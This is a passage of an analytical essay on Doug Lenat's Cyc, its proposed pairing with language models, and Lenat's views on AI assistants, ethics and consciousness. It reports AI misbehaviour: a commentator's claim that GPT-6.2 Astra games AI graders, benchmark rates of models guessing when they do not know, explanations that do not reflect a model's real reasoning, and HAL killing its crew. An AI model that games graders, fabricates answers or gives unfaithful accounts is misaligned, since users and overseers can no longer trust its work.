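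This is probably the best idea in the paper. Lenat's knowledge pump had never started because Cyc could not read well enough, and a language model might be able to do the reading. The weakness is that all the exercises would be in Cyc's own English, which is stilted but unambiguous, whereas ordinary English is hard because it is ambiguous. An experiment could have shown whether practice on Cyc's English helps with ordinary English, but Lenat and Marcus don't report one.

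### The Cleveland Clinic project

The only combined system in the paper that was put to practical use contained no language model. Cycorp and the Cleveland Clinic built it for the US National Library of Medicine. Researchers had databases of the mutations in patients' DNA and the diseases they had gone to hospital with. Statistical programs could find which mutations tended to occur with which diseases, but many of these correlations were noise and had led doctors into fruitless investigations.

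Cyc treated each correlation as a hypothesis and searched for a causal chain of ten to thirty steps that might explain it. In Lenat's example, a mutation produces an altered protein, which catalyses a reaction that raises the level of active vitamin D in the blood. Ten steps later, this interferes with how the body breaks down and renews bone, and the patient gets osteoporosis early in life.

Lenat did not think such a chain deserved more trust than the correlation it explained, but he thought searching for one could help researchers assess the correlation. If Cyc found no chain, the correlation was probably noise. If it found one, researchers could check the patients' records for the intermediate effects it predicted, such as the raised vitamin D.

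He said that a failed prediction counts strongly against a chain, while a successful one counts only somewhat in its favour. Suppose, as a made-up example, that 90 per cent of correct chains pass the vitamin D test, but so do 30 per cent of wrong ones. Passing the test then triples the odds that a chain is correct (0.9 ÷ 0.3), while failing it cuts them to a seventh (0.1 ÷ 0.7).

The check against patient data is the most convincing part of the project because it doesn't depend on Cyc being right. The rule about missing chains is weaker, since Cyc may fail to find a chain only because nobody has entered the relevant biology. Lenat said the method directed researchers to the very small percentage of correlations that had some explanation. Neither he nor the paper gives that percentage or reports how many of those correlations later research confirmed.

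### A smaller reasoner

Lenat and Marcus did not test Cyc in combination with a language model. They write that Cyc has engineering solutions for all sixteen requirements, but describe only some of these solutions and say almost nothing about how Cyc handles analogy, induction or ethics, or how it judges what a listener knows. Lenat also ran the company that would have supplied the logical half of the hybrid, and several of the requirements, such as contexts and competing arguments, match features Cyc already had. Marcus was less attached to Cyc. He wrote after Lenat's death that it had been neither a success nor a failure, that nobody would use it "out of the box" to replace language models, and that its biggest problem for academics was that it was proprietary.

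Tudor, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Building Trustworthy AI by Addressing its 16+2 Desiderata with Goal-Directed Commonsense Reasoning*, offer an open-source alternative called s(CASP). A programmer gives it rules with exceptions, such as "X flies if X is a bird and nothing shows that X is abnormal" and "penguins are abnormal". To answer a question, s(CASP) works backwards from it through the relevant rules, and the resulting chain of reasoning also serves as the explanation. If the rules allow more than one consistent world, s(CASP) keeps them separate. Given that fish can't talk, that cartoon characters can, and that Nemo is a cartoon fish, it produces one world in which Nemo talks and another in which he doesn't. Cyc would handle this with contexts. The attraction of s(CASP) is that a few general mechanisms replace Cyc's 1,100 modules.

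Tudor and colleagues write in their introduction that s(CASP) supports all sixteen requirements, but their table gives it full marks on fifteen and partial marks on analogy. Cyc gets full marks on seven. The marks are their own judgements, which they support with programs a few lines long and with earlier projects. They did not test s(CASP), Cyc and a language model on the same questions. At least one mark is hard to defend. They fail Cyc on breadth and depth of knowledge and pass s(CASP), yet they write in their conclusion that s(CASP) still needs a large foundation of common sense "like Cyc already possesses".

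Unlike Lenat and Marcus, though, they can point to working hybrids. In one, a chatbot that recommends restaurants, a language model turns the customer's sentences into logical statements. s(CASP) applies its rules to determine what information is missing, such as the customer's budget and whether the place must suit families, and then chooses a restaurant. The language model puts the questions and answers into English. This is close to what Lenat proposed, with a small set of rules about restaurants in place of Cyc. The programmers could list in advance what a recommendation depends on, which Lenat thought impossible for life in general. Narrow systems can still be valuable. A Finnish company's s(CASP) guide to administering the drug clozapine has European certification as a medical device.

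### The diagnosis in late 2026

In 2023 Marcus thought language models gave only an illusion of common sense. He wrote that developers might patch one mistake, but similar ones would inevitably turn up. The part of this diagnosis about everyday knowledge now looks the least accurate. Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests AI models, reports in *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) that the leading models can now do most of the basic tasks in its trial benchmark for understanding, planning and acting in the real world. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 79 and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 75.

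Lenat expected systems to be brittle in situations nobody had prepared them for. ARC-AGI-3 tests this directly by placing a model in unfamiliar environments that it must explore and solve. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the announcement of an earlier model, reports that the model scored 99.9 per cent and acted more efficiently than OpenAI's human baseline on 96 per cent of the levels.

Neither benchmark measures common sense as a whole. Davis's point that nobody has a complete list of common sense to test Cyc against also applies to language models. But it is no longer credible that a program can acquire everyday knowledge only if people first write it down in logic.

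Mowshowitz (2026), however, writes in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* that GPT-6.2 Astra solves extremely hard problems but has extreme difficulty telling what the user wanted it to do, and that it seems very good at producing what an AI grader will rate highly. This resembles the old criticism that language models produce text that is merely plausible. Developers now also train models by reinforcement learning, which rewards answers that score well, and an answer can score well without being what the user needed. These are one commentator's impressions, though, not measurements. Mowshowitz had also thought that models no longer had this problem, which suggests a fault in this model more than a limit on all of them.

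Models also still make things up. Artificial Analysis asks them factual questions on a broad range of topics and measures how often they guess when they don't know the answer. At maximum effort, GPT-6.2 Astra guessed in 59 per cent of those cases and the cheaper GPT-6.2 Sol in 55 per cent. A model that knew 60 answers out of 100 and guessed on 59 per cent of the rest would get about 24 wrong.

The rate varies widely between companies. *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (Artificial Analysis, October 2026) gives 50 per cent for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, but 11 per cent for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and 4 per cent for Gemini 4 Argon. Carbon also had the best overall score on the test, so it was not simply declining to answer. OpenAI's rate fell from 92 to 51 per cent with GPT-6 Astra in September, before rising to 59 per cent with its successor (Artificial Analysis, 2026). Developers can evidently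 reduce guessing a great deal without hand-written common sense. The invented journal article therefore looks less like a gap in the model's knowledge of the world than a failure to recognise the limits of that knowledge. Recognising those limits is also on Lenat and Marcus's list.

They had a stronger case about explanations. Current models often write out their reasoning before they answer, which resembles the step-by-step account Lenat wanted, but the written steps may not be the ones that produced the answer. Tudor and colleagues point out that when a user asks a model why it gave an answer, the explanation may fit a different answer or be made up. Cyc avoids this problem because the steps it prints are the ones that led to its conclusion.

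In mathematics, language models and logical checkers already work well together. AlphaProof, a Google DeepMind system built around a language model, solved three of the six problems from the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school pupils. It wrote its proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. A model can propose any plausible step, and Lean accepts only those that follow from the definitions and earlier results.

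This is the first of Lenat and Marcus's combinations, and it needs neither Cyc nor common sense. It works so well partly because mathematical rules have no exceptions, so a long proof is as certain as a short one, whereas a chain of default rules gets weaker as it grows. Mathematicians have also defined their terms exactly and written many of those definitions into Lean by hand. A person still has to judge whether a formal statement means what mathematicians had in mind, because Lean cannot. Nobody has exact definitions for a question about a sick child or a rubbish bag in the road, and a checker would need a large store of everyday knowledge to check the answer.

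## AI as an amplifier of human intelligence, and the values it needs

In *Artificial Intelligence as Common Sense Knowledge*, Lenat describes the goal of AI as "mental amplification". Computers would extend people's thinking, just as cars carry people faster than their muscles could and microphones carry voices farther than their lungs could. Lenat cared more about this than about replacing people at their work or explaining the human mind. He also hoped that machines with common sense would check people's reasoning.

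His comparisons grew bolder over the years. *Birth of a Thinking Machine*, a newspaper profile (Hiltzik, 2001), quotes him as saying that people working with a sufficiently knowledgeable program would be superhuman in the way that people with writing are, compared with people before writing. Twenty years later, on the Lex Fridman Podcast, he said that no invention since language, not even mathematics or the internet, had made a comparable difference to human intelligence. He said that people now see cavemen without language as not really human, and would one day think the same of everyone who lived before lifelong AI "muses". He expected people and AIs to work together, not against each other.

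AI could make people "smarter" by helping them do better while they use it, or by improving how they reason without it. Language did both, but a car helps only while it is being used, and people who drive everywhere may end up slower on foot. Most of the benefits Lenat promised, such as more creative work and fewer misunderstandings, require only that people do better with the machine at hand. But the benefit he stressed most, training in critical thinking, requires that people reason better without it.

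### An assistant from cradle to grave

Lenat expected everyone to have a personal assistant for life, much as people already had Siri or Alexa. It would get to know its user, and the user would learn how far to trust it. It would point out evidence people had neglected, and fallacies and contradictions in things they "would just blithely believe". He thought schools did this badly, and that AI would make good critical thinking easier, "maybe even unavoidable".

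Lenat and Marcus write that the assistant would need a model of what its user knows, can do and cares about, and would revise it over the user's whole life. It would date each revision and keep the old versions, so it could remind someone that they used to find an argument convincing. It would also retract its own earlier answers when new information undermined them. People are bad at this, since someone who gives up a belief often keeps the conclusions they drew from it, and these pile up with age. In a footnote, Lenat and Marcus suggest that AI could serve as a "mental prosthesis or amplifier" to clear them out. Cyc is suited to this because it keeps a record of its own reasoning.

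Cyc could also work out the possible consequences of a plan, and what those might lead to. Lenat said intelligence agencies used it to imagine terrorist attacks before they happened, and he suggested the same method for choosing a college or a career. Many of these consequences depend on what people want and how they will react, so Cycorp's ontologists had to represent emotions in some detail, splitting "love" into 50 or 60 concepts.

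It matters whom such an assistant works for. Lenat imagined a travel company whose tour includes a free day in Geneva. A program that understood the itinerary and noticed that a website visitor was a nurse could mention the Red Cross museum. He said touches like this might well lead her to choose that tour over a competitor's. She might welcome the suggestion, but the program would be working for the company, and a seller can use a detailed model of someone's interests to exploit their weaknesses as easily as an assistant can use it to correct them. Fridman thought AI was more likely to empower people than to let a select few overpower them, because there was a lot of money in improving people's lives. Lenat agreed, and neither mentioned that there is also money in steering what people buy and believe.

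Lenat did attach a condition when he said the assistant would make life less full of mistakes and regrets "if you listen to it". Earlier in the interview, he complained that the internet lets people surround themselves with others who share their views. People who prefer agreement online may also prefer an agreeable assistant to one that keeps finding fallacies. Critical thinking seems unlikely to become unavoidable while people can choose their assistants.

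### What calculators took away

Lenat himself raised the best objection to his own claim. When Fridman suggested that the internet was as big a leap as language, Lenat said he could argue either side, and then argued against it. He had grown up with slide rules, which show the digits of an answer but not where the decimal point goes, so users had to estimate its size. Calculators removed that need, and he thought people had lost their feel for the difference between millions, billions and trillions. He thought search engines had then done the same to knowledge in general, because people who could look everything up could live their whole lives knowing almost nothing.

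Fridman answered that early humans could have made the same complaint about language, and Lenat added that reading about how to make butter is not the same as making it. He concluded that every such dependence brings gains and losses, and that with AI the gain would be larger, mainly because the world needed it. He saw only two ways to make people smarter, AI and biological methods such as genetic engineering, and hoped one of them would arrive in time to help with poverty, starvation and global warming. That need explains why he wanted the gain to be larger, but it is not evidence that it will be.

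The objection seems more serious for Lenat's assistant than for calculators. Someone with a calculator still has to decide what to calculate, but an assistant that spots fallacies takes over the judgement it is supposed to train. A user who waits for its warnings gets no practice in spotting fallacies alone. How serious the problem is probably depends a lot on whether the machine gives the user the correction or makes the user find it. Lenat's company had built a program that made users find the correction themselves.

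### MathCraft

MathCraft was a mathematics program for sixth graders, aged 11 or 12. The pupil helped simulated classmates who were struggling, whereas in most educational software the computer teaches the pupil. Suppose a classmate adds ½ and ⅓ and gets ⅖. The pupil has to work out that the classmate added the tops and the bottoms separately, and then give advice to correct the mistake.

Cyc played the classmates and had to choose mistakes at the edge of what the pupil understood. If the pupil gave good advice, it showed that they now understood the mistake and were less likely to make it, so Cyc stopped making it and moved on to something harder. To the pupil, the classmate seemed to have learned. Lenat thought this made the program engaging. He based the program on the common experience of understanding something properly only after having to explain it, and pointed out that older schools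 had relied on this. In the one-room schoolhouses of the American West, a single teacher had pupils from five to eighteen, and the older ones had to help teach the younger.

Schools turned MathCraft down. According to Lenat, they asked whether 20 hours with it would raise pupils' standardised test scores more than 20 hours of drill. He said it would not, but that pupils would understand more. They replied that they would not adopt it unless scores improved.

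Lenat called this a sad story, and a test that rewards drill may well fail to measure understanding. But he cited no other measurement in the interview, so a school had only his word that MathCraft helped. A trial could have compared the two groups on unfamiliar problems a few months later. It is also unclear whether MathCraft needed Cyc's common sense, because pupils of that age make a fairly limited range of arithmetic mistakes, which programmers could list in advance.

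Even if MathCraft worked as well as Lenat believed, it would be weak evidence for his lifelong assistant, because the assistant would mostly correct the person, while in MathCraft the machine makes the mistakes and the person does the thinking. The assistant could use MathCraft's method, for example by offering a flawed argument and asking the person what was wrong with it, but Lenat did not suggest this.

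### Ideas nobody takes seriously

When Fridman asked Lenat what he would say to the first general AI, Lenat said he would ask it for solutions to the world's big problems that nobody was discussing. He expected it to make some mistakes that people would not, but also to notice people's blind spots. The philosopher Thomas Kuhn argued that scientists work within a shared framework, or paradigm, that they find very hard to leave. As Lenat summarised him, a field more or less has to wait for the older generation to die before its paradigm changes. Lenat hoped that AIs people trusted could speed up that change by questioning the paradigms.

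He gave three examples of discoveries that depended on someone taking an unlikely answer seriously. Einstein did not work out the equations known as the Lorentz transformation. They already existed, and he asked what would follow if they described how the world really works. Physicists measuring electrical resistance at ever lower temperatures expected the usual law to hold, and when the resistance suddenly vanished, colleagues assumed that someone had made an error. And doctors blamed stomach ulcers on stress and acid until an Australian colleague infected himself with the bacterium responsible. (Lenat said the doctor injected it and developed an ulcer. Barry Marshall in fact drank it, and got gastritis.)

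An AI could plausibly have helped with the first, which only required thinking about equations already in print. The second required equipment that could reach the lower temperature. In the third, Marshall already had the right idea but other doctors would not listen, so a machine would have needed better evidence or more authority than he had. Lenat's answer was presumably that the AI would be "trusted". But scientists who accepted an idea because they trusted the machine would be relying on authority, which was what had upset Lenat about his daughter's doctors.

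### Obedience, happiness and the value of a life

Fridman wondered whether an AI would need to fear death, as people do, to achieve much. Lenat thought not, because its makers could build in other motives, such as obeying its users and making them and other people happy. He thought it would also need a lot of knowledge about ethics, above all about the value of human life. In 2001 he had asked Hiltzik whether anyone would let a robot around the house if it did not understand the relative value of a moth and a baby.

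Lenat applied the same idea to HAL, the computer that kills its crew in the film *2001: A Space Odyssey*. In Lenat's account, HAL had orders not to lie to the crew but also to lie to them about the mission, and killing them resolved the contradiction. He said nobody had told HAL that killing is worse than lying, but his team had told Cyc.

That one rule would have solved HAL's problem, but Lenat's built-in motives can conflict too. A user may order something that harms a stranger, or may be happiest if left with a false belief. In the interview, Lenat did not say which motive should take priority. A fixed ranking would not be enough, since the right order depends on the case. Avoiding a little pain may justify a white lie, but a doctor rightly causes a lot of pain to reset a dislocated shoulder.

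Lenat and Marcus use both of these examples in the thirteenth of their sixteen requirements, that an AI should be explicitly ethical. It should follow core principles, such as not lying and not causing physical or emotional harm, and reason about what to do when they conflict. It should keep its promises and respect confidences, except where, for instance, a life is in danger or a court demands the information. Lenat and Marcus do not expect everyone to agree on the principles. They propose many contexts, each of which inherits a general code with its own revisions. One of the very few things that should never change is that everyone the AI affects can inspect the code it is currently following. They describe this as part of the "contract" between an AI and its users.

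The best feature of the requirement is that it gives this right to everyone affected, not only users. A stranger whom an order might harm could at least find out what the system would refuse to do. But reading the code would not let them change it, and the paper does not specify who may revise it.

This is more worrying because Cyc lets specific rules override general ones. If ethical rules worked the same way, a customer's narrow exception would override the general rule against harm. That rule would need special protection. The paper mentions a small core that nobody can alter, but it doesn't list what belongs in it.

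### From a written rule to an action

Telling a system that killing is worse than lying does not by itself stop it from killing. The system must recognise that its next action would kill someone, then find the rule in time, and the rule must override whatever controls its actions. Common sense helps a great deal with recognising the danger, and this is the strongest part of Lenat's case. A household robot with a perfect rule against harming babies is still dangerous if it does not know that babies cannot breathe under a heavy blanket.

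Common sense helps much less with the other two. Cyc can miss a conclusion that its own assertions support. A system can also know a value without being motivated by it, just as a swindler knows that fraud is wrong. Lenat seems to have recognised the difference, since he spoke both of building in motives and of giving the system knowledge about ethics, but he did not explain how to build in a motive. In 2001 he said that Cyc had goals but did not "care" about things in the same sense as people do. Cyc mostly answered questions and left the acting to others, so its record provides little evidence of whether it would have obeyed its own rules under pressure.

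The same gap limits what people can learn from inspecting an ethical code. They can see what the makers intended, but they have to watch the system's behaviour to find out whether it complies. With Cyc, an inspector could at least check whether a given rule was used in reaching a conclusion.

Fridman doubted that anyone could write down some moral choices, such as a doctor's choice between spending money on the dying child in front of them and spending it on all the other dying children. Lenat disagreed, saying that self-driving cars would constantly have to make such choices by comparing bad outcomes by how likely and how severe they are.

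In a made-up example, a car can either brake, with a 1 per cent chance of killing someone, or swerve, with a 50 per cent chance of breaking someone's arm. If it minimises expected harm, it should swerve whenever a death counts as more than 50 times as bad as a broken arm (0.50 ÷ 0.01). This rule is easy to write down, and few people would object to the result. Weighing the harms is harder when the choice is between two strangers' lives, or between the passenger's and a pedestrian's. Someone still has to choose the weights, although any weights they choose can be expressed in logic.

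### Why he expected self-driving cars to come late

Lenat thought fully self-driving cars were further off than most people believed, partly because driving takes much more than controlling the vehicle, as he had learned from the rubbish bags. The other reason was how people react to failures. While he was at a conference in Japan in 1987, a despondent car worker killed himself by climbing past the safety chains and into a machine. The front-page story in effect reported that a robot had killed a worker. Lenat expected the press, the public and the government to pounce on the failures of self-driving cars in the same way, even if the cars prevented more deaths than they caused, because one failure in a thousand is more interesting than 999 successes.

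He gave no date, which makes the forecast hard to judge. By 2025 the American company Waymo was carrying paying passengers in driverless cars in several cities, so public hostility had not kept such cars off the road altogether. His point about the public is also a reason to doubt his hopes for the lifelong assistant, which would have to earn people's trust while making occasional mistakes.

### Consciousness and rights

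Lenat had no doubt that machines could think, since he regarded people as "meat machines". He did not think a machine needed a body to do so. Helen Keller, who was blind and deaf, could talk intelligently about colours and sounds, and he thought an AI could likewise understand sensations and emotions without having them.

He took a similar view of consciousness. Each of us knows only our own directly and takes other people's word for theirs. Cyc represented the fact that it was a computer program, when and where it was running, who was talking to it, what it was trying to do and what it had tried so far. If that is what people mean by consciousness, Lenat said, Cyc already had it. He thought an AI deserved the label as much as anyone if it responded in every way like a conscious being.

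This defines consciousness by what a system can represent and how it responds. Many people use the word to mean that there is something it is like to be the system, and a list of facts about oneself does not obviously produce that. It is also more reasonable to take people's word that they are conscious than to take a machine's. Other people have brains like ours and learned to talk about their experiences by having them, whereas Cycorp's staff wrote Cyc's statements about itself.

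One of Lenat's favourite stories was about the time Cyc asked whether it was a person. It had found that everyone else with permission to change the knowledge base was one. The staff had to tell it, "very sadly", that it was not. A program can arrive at this question by looking for exceptions to a pattern, without caring about the answer, and Lenat called the poignancy unintentional.

He nevertheless expected general AIs to deserve the same basic rights and freedoms as people. He thought people would keep them as "indentured servants" for a short period before everyone realised that this was wrong. He did not reconcile this view with his plan to build in obedience. It is hard to justify designing a general AI to want to obey if it deserves freedom, and users could no longer count on a free AI's obedience to keep them safe. The interview does not cover how people might lose control of such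 a system or how governments should regulate it.
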